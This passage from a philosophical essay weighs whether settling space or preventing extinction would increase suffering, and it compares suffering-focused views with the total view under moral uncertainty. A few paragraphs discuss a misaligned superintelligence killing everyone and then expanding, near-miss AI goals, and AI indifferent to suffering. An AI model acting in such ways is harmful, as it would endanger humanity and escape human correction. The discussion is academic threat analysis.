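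These are good practical reasons, but they don't answer the theoretical objection. If an act is right whenever it minimizes suffering, killing everyone would be right in a case where it minimized suffering, and Smart can stipulate such a case. Knutsson agrees that the argument from character doesn't answer the objection, because people with the best dispositions might never kill everyone, but the act could still be right under the theory. He adds that these replies have the same limitation when traditional utilitarians use them.

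Other moral constraints do answer it, because they change the theory of right action. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a person can give priority to reducing suffering and also believe in rights or rules that forbid killing. Ohlsson's prohibition, for example, forbids obtaining benefits through someone's death. Knutsson's own view is similar. He doesn't adopt a general theory, but thinks we should focus on reducing severe suffering and behave well, which includes being considerate to others.

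The ranking of outcomes can also change. Someone who denies that anything is positively good may still think that being killed is bad for the victim, or that an act of destruction is bad in itself. A violent end to the world could then be worse than its continuation, while a peaceful and voluntary end might not be.

But constraints on killing don't make an empty universe any worse. If humanity ended because everyone freely chose not to have children, negative utilitarians would think the result better than a future with any suffering in it, provided it didn't leave animals worse off. On a weighted view, whether the result was better would depend on how much happiness and suffering the future would otherwise have contained.

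## Whether settling space would increase suffering

How much happiness and suffering a future in space would contain is a factual question, but nobody can observe the answer yet. The answer matters most to people who put suffering first, because on their views nothing is lost if the galaxy stays empty, and settling it could be the worst thing that ever happens.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a probability of about 70 percent that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents, without counting happiness. The estimate is his personal judgment after comparing the ways expansion might add or remove suffering.

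### What counts as an s-risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than all that has occurred on Earth so far. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor distinguish s-risks from existential risks using the example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. Humanity would have achieved nearly everything it could, since only one individual in ten billion would be unhappy. But the unhappy ones would still outnumber all the people who have lived so far by about a hundred trillion to one.

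Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, defines catastrophe more narrowly. Almost every life contains some suffering, so any large increase in population adds to the total, and he thinks it would be trivial to call that a catastrophe. His definition requires lives to be vastly worse on the whole than they would otherwise have been. The 10^25 unhappy individuals would not meet this test. The definition makes sense if happiness can compensate for suffering, but a negative utilitarian will object that it excludes the outcome she fears.

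### How expansion could add suffering

Settlers might spread wildlife beyond Earth by terraforming other planets (making them habitable) or by sending out capsules of simple life that would evolve there. Tomasik thinks this would multiply suffering because so many wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. For this to become an s-risk, people would have to spread life to a great many planets, and the resulting animals would have to be sentient, have bad lives and receive no help. Tomasik doubts that terraforming will matter much. He expects it to take thousands of years, while digital minds as capable as ours should arrive within a few hundred and won't need habitable planets.

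Even an unlikely space settlement programme could matter if it were large enough. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes from a suffering-focused standpoint, supposes a one-in-a-million chance that people fill the equivalent of a million Earths with wildlife or simulations of it. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering, as much as humanity could remove by ending all such suffering on Earth. DiGiovanni calls these numbers conservative, but he chose them for illustration.

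Digital minds are another possible source of suffering. A civilization with the energy of many stars could run an enormous number of simulations. Tomasik imagines scientists simulating evolution on different kinds of planets, military planners simulating battles in fine detail, and people keeping simulated pets. These would be an s-risk only if computers can be conscious, the simulations are detailed enough to produce consciousness, and the people running them don't know or don't care that the minds suffer. Gloor thinks that even a 5 percent chance that such minds can suffer would make the risk serious, given how many there might be. Bostrom's estimate of 10^38 future minds also assumes that computers can be conscious, so anyone who relies on it can't dismiss the risk by arguing that they can't be.

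Large computations could also produce suffering that nobody intended. Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a program that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer. His main candidates are algorithms that learn from reward and punishment. Althaus and Gloor warn that an AI with no concern for suffering would use such subroutines if they gave it even the slightest advantage. This would happen on a large scale only if processes like pain were useful for computation and painless alternatives were at least slightly less efficient. Nobody knows whether either is true. Althaus and Gloor also acknowledge that some subroutines might be happy. Their happiness could offset the suffering on the total view, but not on negative utilitarianism.

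The philosopher Émile Torres emphasizes the danger of war between distant settlements. In 2018, Torres reassessed Bostrom's rule that we should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which seems to favour expansion because staying on Earth might waste most of humanity's potential. Torres replied that expansion could itself be disastrous. Settlements would develop different values, and their inhabitants might eventually become different species. They would also be too far apart for a shared government to keep the peace. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people without a common ruler have reason to fear one another and to attack first, and Torres expects settlements to be in the same position. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the conclusion that every second of delay in colonizing space is "immensely desirable".

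Gottlieb cites an analysis by Kevin Kohler that supports the point about government. Kohler draws on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires to suggest that a state can hold together only if a message can reach its edge in about three months and an army in about six. Mars would be close enough, but a message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

However, the same distances also make attacks difficult. Torres's argument requires settlements to have both a motive for war and weapons that work across light years. Such a war would be an s-risk only if it also caused prolonged suffering, not just quick deaths. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, agrees that s-risks deserve attention but finds this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. He worries that people will take it too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in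 space.

Threats could create suffering more directly than war. Althaus and Gloor point out that a ruthless faction might threaten to do something terrible, such as creating minds in agony, unless a compassionate rival gives in. This threat would work only against a rival who cared about those minds, so a more compassionate civilization could be more vulnerable.

Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each scenario is unlikely, the chance that at least one happens may be fairly high. If five independent scenarios each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 percent. But their scenarios are not independent, because several of them require digital minds that can suffer. If there is a 5 percent chance that such minds are possible, the chance that at least one of the scenarios that depend on them happens is at most 5 percent.

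Although Althaus and Gloor worry about these risks, they expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if extremes of each count equally. They object only to extreme confidence, such as some effective altruists' estimate, given to them in conversation, of a million to one for the ratio of happiness to suffering. They also think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but extremely good futures, so a typical future could be much less good than the average.

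### Whether settlement makes us safer

The main argument for settling space as a safety measure is that humanity would be harder to wipe out if it lived on several worlds. Gottlieb notes that this works only if a disaster on one world doesn't also strike the others. Settlements on Mars would probably survive an asteroid impact on Earth, but they would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. Even when settlement does reduce risk, the money might achieve more elsewhere. The argument also concerns only survival, so it won't reassure anyone who fears what the survivors will do. *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle* (Lo Sapio, 2026) proposes a principle for evaluating space programmes such as Artemis.

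Gottlieb considers six dangers of space expansion identified by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. They include war, tyranny, and the misuse of asteroid-deflection technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth. Deudney also fears that settlers will relax restraints on dangerous technology, diverge into hostile cultures or species, and create unforeseen dangers.

Gottlieb replies by comparing each danger with what would happen if we stayed on Earth. Settlers could use asteroids as weapons, but bases across the solar system would also make it easier to stop natural impacts. People will probably modify their bodies and build advanced AI whether or not they leave Earth. He concedes that conflict between diverging societies may be a real problem. He is less convincing on tyranny. He doubts that losing some familiar freedoms in early colonies would amount to an s-risk, but this barely addresses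 the danger of a cruel regime that lasts.

Gottlieb also discusses an example from Marko Kovic in which ten billion people on Earth live about as well as people do today. On Venus, two billion people have chronic breathing problems because terraforming failed, and half a million on Mars are even worse off because of constant radiation. Gottlieb argues that if the settlers' lives are still worth living, this future is better under most reasonable theories than one in which they never exist. It would not be better under strict person-affecting views, or under views that give suffering enough extra weight.

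Gottlieb is hopeful partly because people often cause suffering as a side effect of getting something else they want. Factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, so meat grown without animals could make them unnecessary. Raising livestock in a space colony would be impractical, which gives settlers a reason to develop the alternative. He acknowledges that his argument about meat doesn't show that settlers would avoid creating new kinds of suffering. If pressed, he would say that we should colonize space, but he isn't especially confident.

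### Would our descendants care?

The most detailed dispute about expansion concerns the value of preventing extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that survival is likely to make the long-term future better. They judge outcomes by welfare and think most of what is at stake lies in futures where our descendants settle space. DiGiovanni accepts that their conclusion is probably right if suffering doesn't matter much more than happiness. He denies that it holds on suffering-focused views, and thinks that on some other views it is less secure than they suggest.

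Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to know more than we do and to have better conditions for moral reflection. Our descendants' concern for others should therefore, on average, resemble what we would want after careful thought, and they will have the technology to act on it. For the same reasons, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that if anyone deliberately shapes the experiences of powerless beings such as AI tools, it will more often be to make them happy than to make them suffer.

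DiGiovanni replies that even if future people are wiser than us, they won't necessarily make the future good. Someone in 1921 might have predicted that moral progress would prevent a large increase in the suffering humans cause, and factory farming would have proved them wrong. Artificial minds are even stranger to us than animals, so we may find it harder to sympathize with them. Selection could also make the future worse, because the values that spread most successfully need not be the kindest. For example, a civilization that wants as much life as possible will probably settle more of space than one that expands only when it can prevent suffering.

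Neither side has much evidence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz can point to growing concern for other people and animals, and DiGiovanni to the growth of factory farming over the same period. It isn't clear which trend better predicts how a much more powerful civilization would act.

DiGiovanni has another argument that doesn't require giving suffering priority. Many people think a good future needs a combination of things, such as freedom, knowledge and real relationships, not just pleasure. But pain can be very bad by itself. If so, futures that miss part of the combination may contain little of value but a great deal of suffering. The best futures could outweigh this if they were good enough, so the argument lowers the expected value of survival without showing that it is negative.

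If humanity survives, later generations can decide not to settle space if doing so would be bad, but a civilization wise enough to stop would probably avoid most of the dangers of expansion anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves say that people would need to pass a possibly high threshold of understanding, coordination and concern for others before they gave up space. The futures that worry DiGiovanni are mostly ones in which compassionate people have lost control, so they could not make that choice.

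### Rescuing others

If humans survive, they could also reduce suffering that would continue without them, such as that of wild animals on Earth. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest reasons for someone who puts suffering first to want humanity to survive. But helping wild animals would take a large coordinated effort, and he notes that many people, including many ethical vegans, oppose interfering with nature.

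Our descendants might also help creatures on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly calculated that such rescues would reduce more suffering than expansion would cause, assuming that future people would devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to aims opposed to them. DiGiovanni kept their other assumptions but thought the ratio should be at most 10, which reversed the result. Nobody can measure this ratio now, so the calculation mainly shows how much the result depends on it.

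Tomasik is more sceptical about rescues because we don't know whether there is anyone to rescue. Most alien life might resemble bacteria or plants. Even if every planet had suffering animals and our descendants saved them all, he would expect expansion to increase suffering. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that used much more of it could run far more minds than the planet ever supported, so even a low rate of suffering among them could add up to more than the rescue had prevented. This seems right if civilizations use the energy to run minds that can suffer, but someone more hopeful about the future would question that assumption.

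### What would replace humanity

Someone who fears expansion into space should not assume that human extinction would prevent it. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and spread, or aliens might settle the same region later. An AI system that killed everyone could also expand by itself, since more matter and energy would help it achieve almost any goal. Human survival would not necessarily lead to expansion either, since humanity could last a billion years without ever leaving Earth.

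Suppose we are interested only in minimizing suffering and think that human expansion would increase it. Let x be how many times worse expansion by nonhumans would be, and let p be the probability that they would expand if we died out. DiGiovanni points out that human survival then reduces expected suffering only if

x × p > 1.

If p is 30 percent, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess, nonhuman expansion would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as ours. The true threshold is slightly higher, because latecomers would reach less of the universe. Another species on Earth might need millions of years to develop advanced technology, and aliens might need billions.

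Tomasik adds that humans might lose control of their own expansion. Suppose that expansion guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as expansion by a typical alien civilization. If human values were sure to stay in control, human expansion would be better whenever the chance of aliens taking our place exceeded 50 percent. If there were a 50 percent chance that something else would take over and behave like typical aliens, the chance of aliens taking our place would have to exceed 75 percent. The figure rises to 90 percent if humans and aliens each have a 50 percent chance of losing control to an AI that would cause four times as much suffering as typical aliens. Tomasik chose numbers like these to illustrate the comparison, and he remains unsure whether human expansion would be better.

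More recent work makes replacement seem more likely. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* cites a best guess that other civilizations would eventually take at least 84 percent of the resources humanity would otherwise have used. If we use that share in place of p, their expansion needs to be only about 1.2 times as bad as ours for human survival to reduce suffering. The estimate assumes, at a minimum, that our choices also determine what exact copies of us elsewhere do, an assumption many people will reject. The post also considers the hypothesis that humanity's expansion would be about as valuable as anyone else's. If so, most of the good or harm we would do in space would happen even if we never expanded.

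The 84 percent figure comes from a model with disputed assumptions, the 30 percent figure is a guess, and Tomasik's inputs are illustrative. None of them is measured, since the only technological civilization we can study is our own, and it hasn't settled another planet. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, another reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, focuses on the main uncertainties. An essay from the Sentience Institute notes that prioritizing extinction risks assumes that survival and interstellar colonization have a highly positive expected value. If that value were only slightly positive, there would be a strong case for improving the future instead.

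### Priorities for preventing the worst

Gloor considers what these uncertainties imply for "downside-focused" views, which, given the facts, recommend making bad outcomes less likely over making good ones more likely. He imagines a 10 percent chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now and a 10 percent chance that expansion fills space with suffering. Turning the first future into a paradise would remove the suffering on one planet. Reducing the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering in expectation, because that future would contain so many more beings.

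Work against nuclear war and pandemics ranks low on such views. Gloor estimates a roughly 80 to 90 percent chance that a large catastrophe of this kind would only delay space colonization, because survivors would rebuild. He bases this largely on conversations with researchers who had studied recovery. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make colonization somewhat more likely. It could also make the future more peaceful and preserve better values, which would reduce suffering. Gloor tentatively thinks this benefit is too small to outweigh the added risk from expansion. He is more doubtful about projects that would help civilization rebuild after a collapse, since a rebuilt civilization might expand with worse values than ours. But for the sake of cooperation, he opposes any attempt to increase the risk of extinction.

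He treats AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend, as a separate case. A pandemic that killed everyone would at least stop human expansion, but a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone and then expand without concern for suffering. An AI that cared about suffering could avoid painful simulations or use slightly less efficient machines to spare the minds inside them. Preventing extinction by AI can therefore also prevent an s-risk. But DiGiovanni tentatively thinks misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

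Gloor also worries about near misses, in which an AI's goals are almost right. An AI meant to create as many happy minds as possible might use a flawed definition of happiness and create vast numbers of minds that suffer. Or an AI might do exactly what its makers want while they ignore digital minds as simple as insects. An AI with goals unrelated to minds would be less likely to make these particular mistakes. Gloor therefore judges alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views when it pays little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when it aims to avoid them. He favours systems that people can still correct and advises against trying to give early AI systems a complete set of human values. He also gives very high priority to policies that prevent a careless race to build AI.

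Tomasik similarly would rather make expansion more humane than try to stop it. He thinks opponents have little chance of preventing it, and that the people who develop the technology will eventually hold most of the power. He therefore suggests a bargain in which suffering reducers accept expansion and its supporters agree to safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife or running simulations that contain suffering. This could protect more beings than open opposition would. But if distant settlements are beyond the reach of any government, as Torres fears, it is unclear who would enforce the agreement.

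## Five futures judged by each view, and choosing when unsure

Arguments about settling space mix moral disagreement with guesses about how settlers would behave. The five futures below are hypothetical, and we stipulate how each one turns out so that only the moral disagreement remains.

Eight billion people are alive, and each has 5 units of welfare still to come, which makes 4 × 10^10 units in all.

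- Future A: everyone dies painlessly now.
- Future B: everyone lives on, but nobody else is ever born.
- Future C: another 10^12 people live on Earth, 99 percent of them with a welfare of +10 and 1 percent with −10.
- Future D: another 10^16 people live in space, in the same proportions.
- Future E: another 10^12 people live in a permanent dystopia, each with a welfare of −5.

People alive today fare equally well in B, C, D and E. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that good lives contain no suffering and bad lives contain no happiness. The people born later then experience the following:

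| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.9 × 10^12 | 10^11 | 9.8 × 10^12 |
| D | 9.9 × 10^16 | 10^15 | 9.8 × 10^16 |
| E | 0 | 5 × 10^12 | −5 × 10^12 |

On the total view, the future lives in D add 9.8 × 10^16 units of value, 10,000 times as much as those in C. But D also contains 200 times as much suffering as E, the dystopia, because the one percent of D's 10^16 future people who suffer are a hundred times as many as the people in E, and each is twice as badly off.

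### What each view implies

Humanity dies out early in A and B, so both are existential catastrophes under the extinction half of Bostrom's definition, whatever one values. The last column of the next table applies the other half, the destruction of potential, taking potential to mean the best of the five futures. It lists the futures that fall short of the best by at least 4 × 10^10 units, the amount today's people lose in A. The numbers are welfare from now on, as each view counts it.

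| View | A | B | C | D | E | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0 | 4 × 10^10 | 9.84 × 10^12 | 9.8 × 10^16 (best) | −4.96 × 10^12 (worst) | A, B, C, E |
| Existing people only | 0 (worst) | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^10 | A |
| Asymmetry with the decomposition principle | 0 | 4 × 10^10 (best) | −6 × 10^10 | −10^15 (worst) | −4.96 × 10^12 | A, C, D, E |
| Asymmetry without it | worse than B | not worse than any | neither better nor worse than B | neither better nor worse than B | worse than B and C | A and E, compared with B |
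| Thomas's wide, hard view | ruled out | permitted | permitted | permitted | ruled out | A, E |
| Negative utilitarianism | 0 (joint best) | 0 (joint best) | −10^11 | −10^15 (worst) | −5 × 10^12 | C, D, E |

On the total view, C is a catastrophe even though 99 percent of the people in it have good lives, because it achieves only a ten-thousandth of what D would. If only existing people count, C is no loss. But the dystopia is no loss either, because none of its victims is alive yet, and few people could accept that conclusion.

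Under the decomposition principle, a bad change plus a neutral one makes things worse. Combined with the asymmetry, this implies that C is worse than B. The numbers in that row also depend on adding up the bad lives and counting the good ones as zero. The miserable lives in C come to 10^11 units, more than the 4 × 10^10 that today's people would lose by dying, so even A ranks above C.

Without the decomposition principle, the good lives in C can offset the bad ones, but greedy neutrality can also cancel the deaths in A. An outcome in which today's people die and 10^12 others all live at +10 has a higher total than C, yet it only adds good lives to A, so C is no better than A.

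Under greedy neutrality, D is not even better than the dystopia, E. If 10^12 of the people in D had a welfare of −5 and all the others had +10, the total would be higher than in D, yet this outcome only adds good lives to E. Mogensen presented a smaller case in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted by Tremlett (2025), an online debate about whether to prioritize survival or better futures. In one outcome, Ben exists at −2, and in the other, Cleo and Dan exist instead, at 2 each. Mogensen showed by similar steps that the principle of neutrality implies the outcome without Ben's bad life is not better, which he called absurd.

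Thomas's rule avoids these results because it compares equal numbers of future people before it considers any extra ones. C and D each score 0 against B, so we may choose any of the three. C and D each beat E by 10^12 × (9.8 + 5), or 1.48 × 10^13.

Under negative utilitarianism, A and B tie only because of the assumption that good lives contain no suffering. If today's people have even a little suffering ahead of them, A is better. D is by far the worst future, even though 99 percent of the people in it have good lives and nobody in E does.

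### How much extra weight suffering needs

Weighted views fall between the total view and negative utilitarianism. If a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness, the future lives in D are worth

9.9 × 10^16 − k × 10^15,

which is negative when k is greater than 99. C has the same break-even weight because it has the same mix of lives. A larger population raises the stakes without changing which side wins. Above a weight of about 99.5, D is worse than the dystopia.

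The break-even weight of 99 depends on how common and how severe the suffering is. It would fall to 9 if 10 percent of people lived at −10, and to 9.9 if 1 percent lived at −100. Two people who both give suffering ten times as much weight as happiness could therefore disagree about D because one of them imagines worse lives for its worst-off people.

### Maximizing expected moral value

Many people find more than one of these views partly convincing. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, ask how such a person should choose. She could follow the theory she thinks is most likely to be right, which is called My Favourite Theory. But if her favourite has only a 10 percent chance of being right, she might choose an option that she is 90 percent sure is much worse than another. Her choice would also depend on how she counted theories, since splitting her favourite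 into several versions could make a different theory the favourite.

Greaves and Ord focus on another approach, which treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. For each theory, the decision-maker multiplies the value it gives an option by her credence in the theory (how likely she thinks it is to be correct). She then adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest expected moral value. A theory with low credence can determine the choice if much more is at stake under it, just as people lock their bicycles although a thief is unlikely to come on any given day. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* suggests that moral uncertainty also bears on how we trade suffering against happiness. Mogensen likewise wants an assessment of humanity's future to reflect uncertainty about which theory of value is right, though he notes that some philosophers deny that this uncertainty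 affects what we ought to do.

Suppose seven billion people can each give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Their combined sacrifice equals the welfare of 7 million whole lives. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century, the future holds 7 × 10^13 lives, and the lower risk saves 700 million of them in expectation. On the total view, the gain exceeds the sacrifice by 693 million lives, or 99 times the sacrifice. Someone divided between the total view and a view that counts only present people should therefore make the sacrifice if her credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of her credence in the other.

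Greaves and Ord find a much larger imbalance for space settlement. They suppose that present people accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a century so that humanity can settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The gain from settlement on the total view is 100 million times as large as the loss on the person-affecting view.

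They prove a general result behind these examples. As the possible future population grows, the amount at stake on the total view grows without limit. On average utilitarianism, variable value theories, and views that count only present or necessary people, the total view's preferred option can be worse than the alternative by no more than some fixed amount. So however little credence someone gives the total view, a large enough population will make it determine their choice.

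Critical-level views complicate this because their stakes also grow without limit. Someone who gives 40 percent credence to the total view and 10 percent to a view with critical level c should choose as if she gave 50 percent to a view with critical level c ÷ 5. Future people in D have an average welfare of 9.8, so this combined level counts against creating them only if it is above 9.8.

### Large-scale suffering

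Greaves and Ord don't include negative utilitarianism in their list of theories. They say that a theory can avoid being overpowered only if its objection to the total view's choice also grows without limit, and they doubt that any serious theory they left out meets this condition. Negative utilitarianism seems to meet it, because suffering grows as fast as the population if the proportion of miserable people stays the same. The total view therefore doesn't have to prevail, however large the population is.

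In our example the total view prevails for a different reason, which is that most of the lives are good. Suppose we put both theories on a shared scale by counting a unit of suffering as equally bad on each. D is then better than B by 9.8 × 10^16 on the total view and worse by 10^15 on negative utilitarianism. B has the higher expected moral value only if

credence in negative utilitarianism > 98 × credence in the total view.

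Someone with 95 percent credence in negative utilitarianism and 5 percent in the total view should still favour D. If a tenth of the people in D were miserable instead of a hundredth, someone would need only 8 times as much credence in negative utilitarianism as in the total view to stop favouring D.

### Can we compare stakes across theories?

These results require a shared scale, and the theories may not provide one. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with four people whose average welfare is 50 and sixteen people whose average is 25. The larger group is better by 200 units on the total view, and the smaller group is better by 25 on the average view. With equal credence in both, we should apparently prefer the larger group. But we can multiply all the average view's scores by a million without changing how it ranks anything, and the smaller group then wins. Some philosophers, including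 Broome, conclude that comparisons of this kind are impossible, and if they are right, we can't calculate expected moral value.

The shared scale used above relies on what the theories have in common. The total view and a present-people view agree about how good it is to improve the life of someone alive today, so we can set those values equal. Negative utilitarianism and the total view agree about adding suffering but disagree about adding happiness, and it isn't obvious that agreement about suffering alone is enough to fix the scale.

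Another method rescales the theories so that the distance between the best and worst options is the same on each. On the total view, D is the best future and E is the worst. On negative utilitarianism, A and B are joint best and D is the worst. After rescaling, the choice between B and D matters almost equally on both theories, so negative utilitarianism needs about as much credence as the total view to prevail, instead of 98 times as much. But this result depends on the list of options. If we add a sixth future with 10^16 units of suffering and no happiness beyond that of people alive today, without changing B or D, negative utilitarianism needs about 9 times as much credence as the total view.

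Greaves and Ord report that the second kind of method makes it much harder for one theory to overpower the rest. They also consider that theories may include their own stakes, so that someone could believe a version of the total view on which every choice matters more than it does on another version. Another suggestion is that each person has to adopt some scale, but many scales are reasonable. In that case, two people with the same credences could reasonably choose different futures.

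Their analysis also leaves out theories that don't rank every pair of outcomes or whose rankings form a circle, which they say they don't yet know how to handle. The asymmetry without the decomposition principle leaves many outcomes unranked, and Thomas's pairwise verdicts can form a circle. So the analysis doesn't show that the total view overpowers the theories that defenders of the asymmetry are most likely to hold.

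### Domination by extreme views

Letting a theory you mostly disbelieve decide what you do can seem wrong. Greaves and Ord compare this with a puzzle Bostrom called Pascal's Mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you name. However unlikely his story is, you can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, yet doing so seems foolish.

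They think decisions about extinction and space settlement are more like buying insurance than paying the mugger. Insurance makes sense even when the chance of a fire is well below 1 percent, and they doubt that an honest inquirer could have credence below roughly that level in the total view and its critical-level relatives. They are more troubled that someone with almost no credence in these views must still prefer a huge population with lives only slightly above her combined critical level to any smaller population with wonderful lives. They suggest that the method may need to be modified for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, and accept that some readers will reject it altogether.

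A suffering-focused view could also dominate the choice. On a lexical threshold view, one tortured life outweighs any number of good lives. If we represent this by giving a tortured life infinite negative value, even a one-in-a-billion credence in the view is enough to decide against C and D if either contains a tortured life. Anyone who rejects this result as fanatical needs to explain why the total view may dominate with a credence of 1 percent. One possible answer is that the total view's stakes are finite while the threshold view's are infinite, but this difference depends on the choice of scale.

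The total view has a similar problem even for someone who is certain of it. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a good society that stays in our solar system for about five billion years. There may be 10^22 stars within reach, so a society that used all of them could be more than 10^22 times as large. On the total view, a one-in-10^22 chance of that larger society, with near-certain extinction otherwise, could be better than a guarantee of the smaller one. MacAskill calls this the most problematic implication of classical utilitarianism. Our example has a milder version, since a 1-in-5,000 chance of D, with A otherwise, has about twice the expected value of C.

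He suggests that value might have an upper limit, in which case the solar-system society may already be more than halfway to it. Tyler John, another participant, finds it strange that extra happy people would stop mattering beyond some number. MacAskill doesn't claim to have a satisfying alternative. He thinks the future can still contain far more value than the present century, even if value doesn't rise in proportion to the number of happy people.

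### Bargaining and a hybrid view

Bargaining is an alternative to adding up values across theories. Someone divided between two views can imagine a delegate for each negotiating, with influence that reflects her credences. Suppose the delegates for the total view and negative utilitarianism have equal influence and will toss a coin between D and B if they can't agree. If they don't agree, the total view's delegate can expect a value of 4.9 × 10^16, half of D's, and the negative utilitarian delegate can expect suffering of 5 × 10^14, also half of D's.

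Both delegates would do better than with the coin toss if they agreed to half as many people in space and could ensure that nobody was miserable. With 5 × 10^15 people at +10, the total is 5 × 10^16 and there is no suffering. This requires no common scale, because each delegate only compares the deal with the coin toss. But the result depends on what happens if negotiations fail, which is partly a matter of choice, and there may be no such deal if preventing suffering requires giving up too much.

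Real people with different values could also make such deals. John guesses there might be a one-in-20 chance that our descendants achieve a suitably ideal form of trade. A person divided between moral views can use bargaining to make up her own mind whether or not anyone else agrees to trade.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell offers a hybrid theory instead of a method for choosing between theories. He thinks we have strong reasons to care about people who already exist, for their own sake, and weaker impersonal reasons to bring good lives into existence. On his view, having another child is no substitute for saving one who is drowning, but a future utopia is still better than a barren planet. He doesn't think the value of good lives obliges us to have children, just as valuing the lives of people on dialysis doesn't oblige us to give up a kidney.

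Many small reasons to create future lives can still add up to outweigh the interests of people alive today. If future welfare counts for a thousandth as much as the welfare of people alive today, the future lives in C are worth 9.8 × 10^9 units, less than the 4 × 10^10 units that today's people have ahead of them. Those in D are worth 9.8 × 10^13 units, more than 2,000 times as much as today's people have left. The hybrid therefore favours today's people over moderate gains to the future, but agrees with the total view when the future population is astronomically large. Today's people would get the greater weight in D only if future welfare counted for less than one part in 2.4 million.

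If we discount future happiness but not future suffering, the hybrid becomes a weighted view. D is then worse than B when a unit of future happiness counts less than 1/99 as much as a unit of suffering. Chappell's reasons for giving extra weight to existing people don't settle whether we should discount bad future lives too, so someone worried about suffering could accept the hybrid and still oppose expansion.

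### Aims that several views share

We can support some improvements without choosing between the views. Suppose that future people will settle space anyway and we can reduce the share with miserable lives from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, with everyone else having good lives. That moves 9 × 10^13 people from −10 to +10. This is worth 1.8 × 10^15 units on the total view and Thomas's view, and it removes 9 × 10^14 units of suffering on negative utilitarianism. Both versions of the asymmetry favour it too. Of the views in the table, only the one that counts just existing people gives no reason to do it, and it gives no reason against it either.

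Preventing the dystopia has almost the same support. Every view in the table except negative utilitarianism also supports preventing A when the alternative is B. But when the alternative is C or D, which have large future populations, the asymmetry favours A if it is combined with the decomposition principle. Without that principle, it doesn't rank A against either of them.

We don't know which future survival would bring. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that we may be completely ignorant of whether the distant future would be good or bad on balance. He points out that economic and political forecasts become unreliable within about ten years, whereas arguments for preventing extinction often assume that lives will go well for 100 million years or more. If we are that ignorant, he thinks we should consider good futures and equally bad ones equally likely, so they cancel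 out. Then, even on the total view, the main reasons left to prevent existential catastrophes are to save people alive at the time and to avoid astronomical suffering.

Kruus applies this to a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. If the programme protects 10^16 years of future life, it costs less per year of life on five of six estimates than the best global health charities, which spend roughly $100. If only people alive today count, it costs more than those charities on most of the estimates. His table gives a best case of $31.57 per year of life for people alive today, but his stated inputs give about $3,100, which strengthens that conclusion.

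He also claims that the programme becomes competitive again if we put the chance of a future that is good on balance at 50.1 percent. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the figure looks too low. If good and bad futures are spread evenly across his range, the programme needs about an 81 percent chance of a good future to be competitive at the costs he reports. He is right, though, that odds slightly better than even can matter when populations are large enough. If survival leads either to D or to an equally large future that is as bad as D is good, a 50.00002 percent chance of D is enough for the expected value of future lives to equal that of everyone alive today.

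The odds are unlikely to be exactly even. We know that people usually try to improve their own lives, even if experts may be unable to predict elections a decade ahead. But factory farming is a reason not to expect the same care for others, so the odds could lean either way. Complete ignorance wouldn't reassure a negative utilitarian either. If D and its reverse are equally likely, survival brings an expected 5 × 10^16 units of suffering, which on that view no happiness can cancel.

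The participants in Tremlett's symposium discussed whether an extra unit of effort should go towards preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, favours improving the future because of the asymmetry. He argues that preventing extinction saves billions of existing people, but that far more people could benefit from a better future if humanity survives. MacAskill objects that this runs into the non-identity problem, and St Jules replies by appealing to wide views. In our example, Thomas's view gives us 370 times as much reason to replace the dystopia with C as to save today's eight billion people from A.

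MacAskill expects better futures to remain the more neglected cause. Almost everyone wants to avoid being killed, and like Shulman and Thornley, he uses official figures for the value of a life to argue that Americans would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. Tremlett doubts that we can infer this from figures meant for much smaller trade-offs. But few people are working to ensure that a civilization spread across the stars uses its resources well, so MacAskill thinks additional work on that could achieve more.

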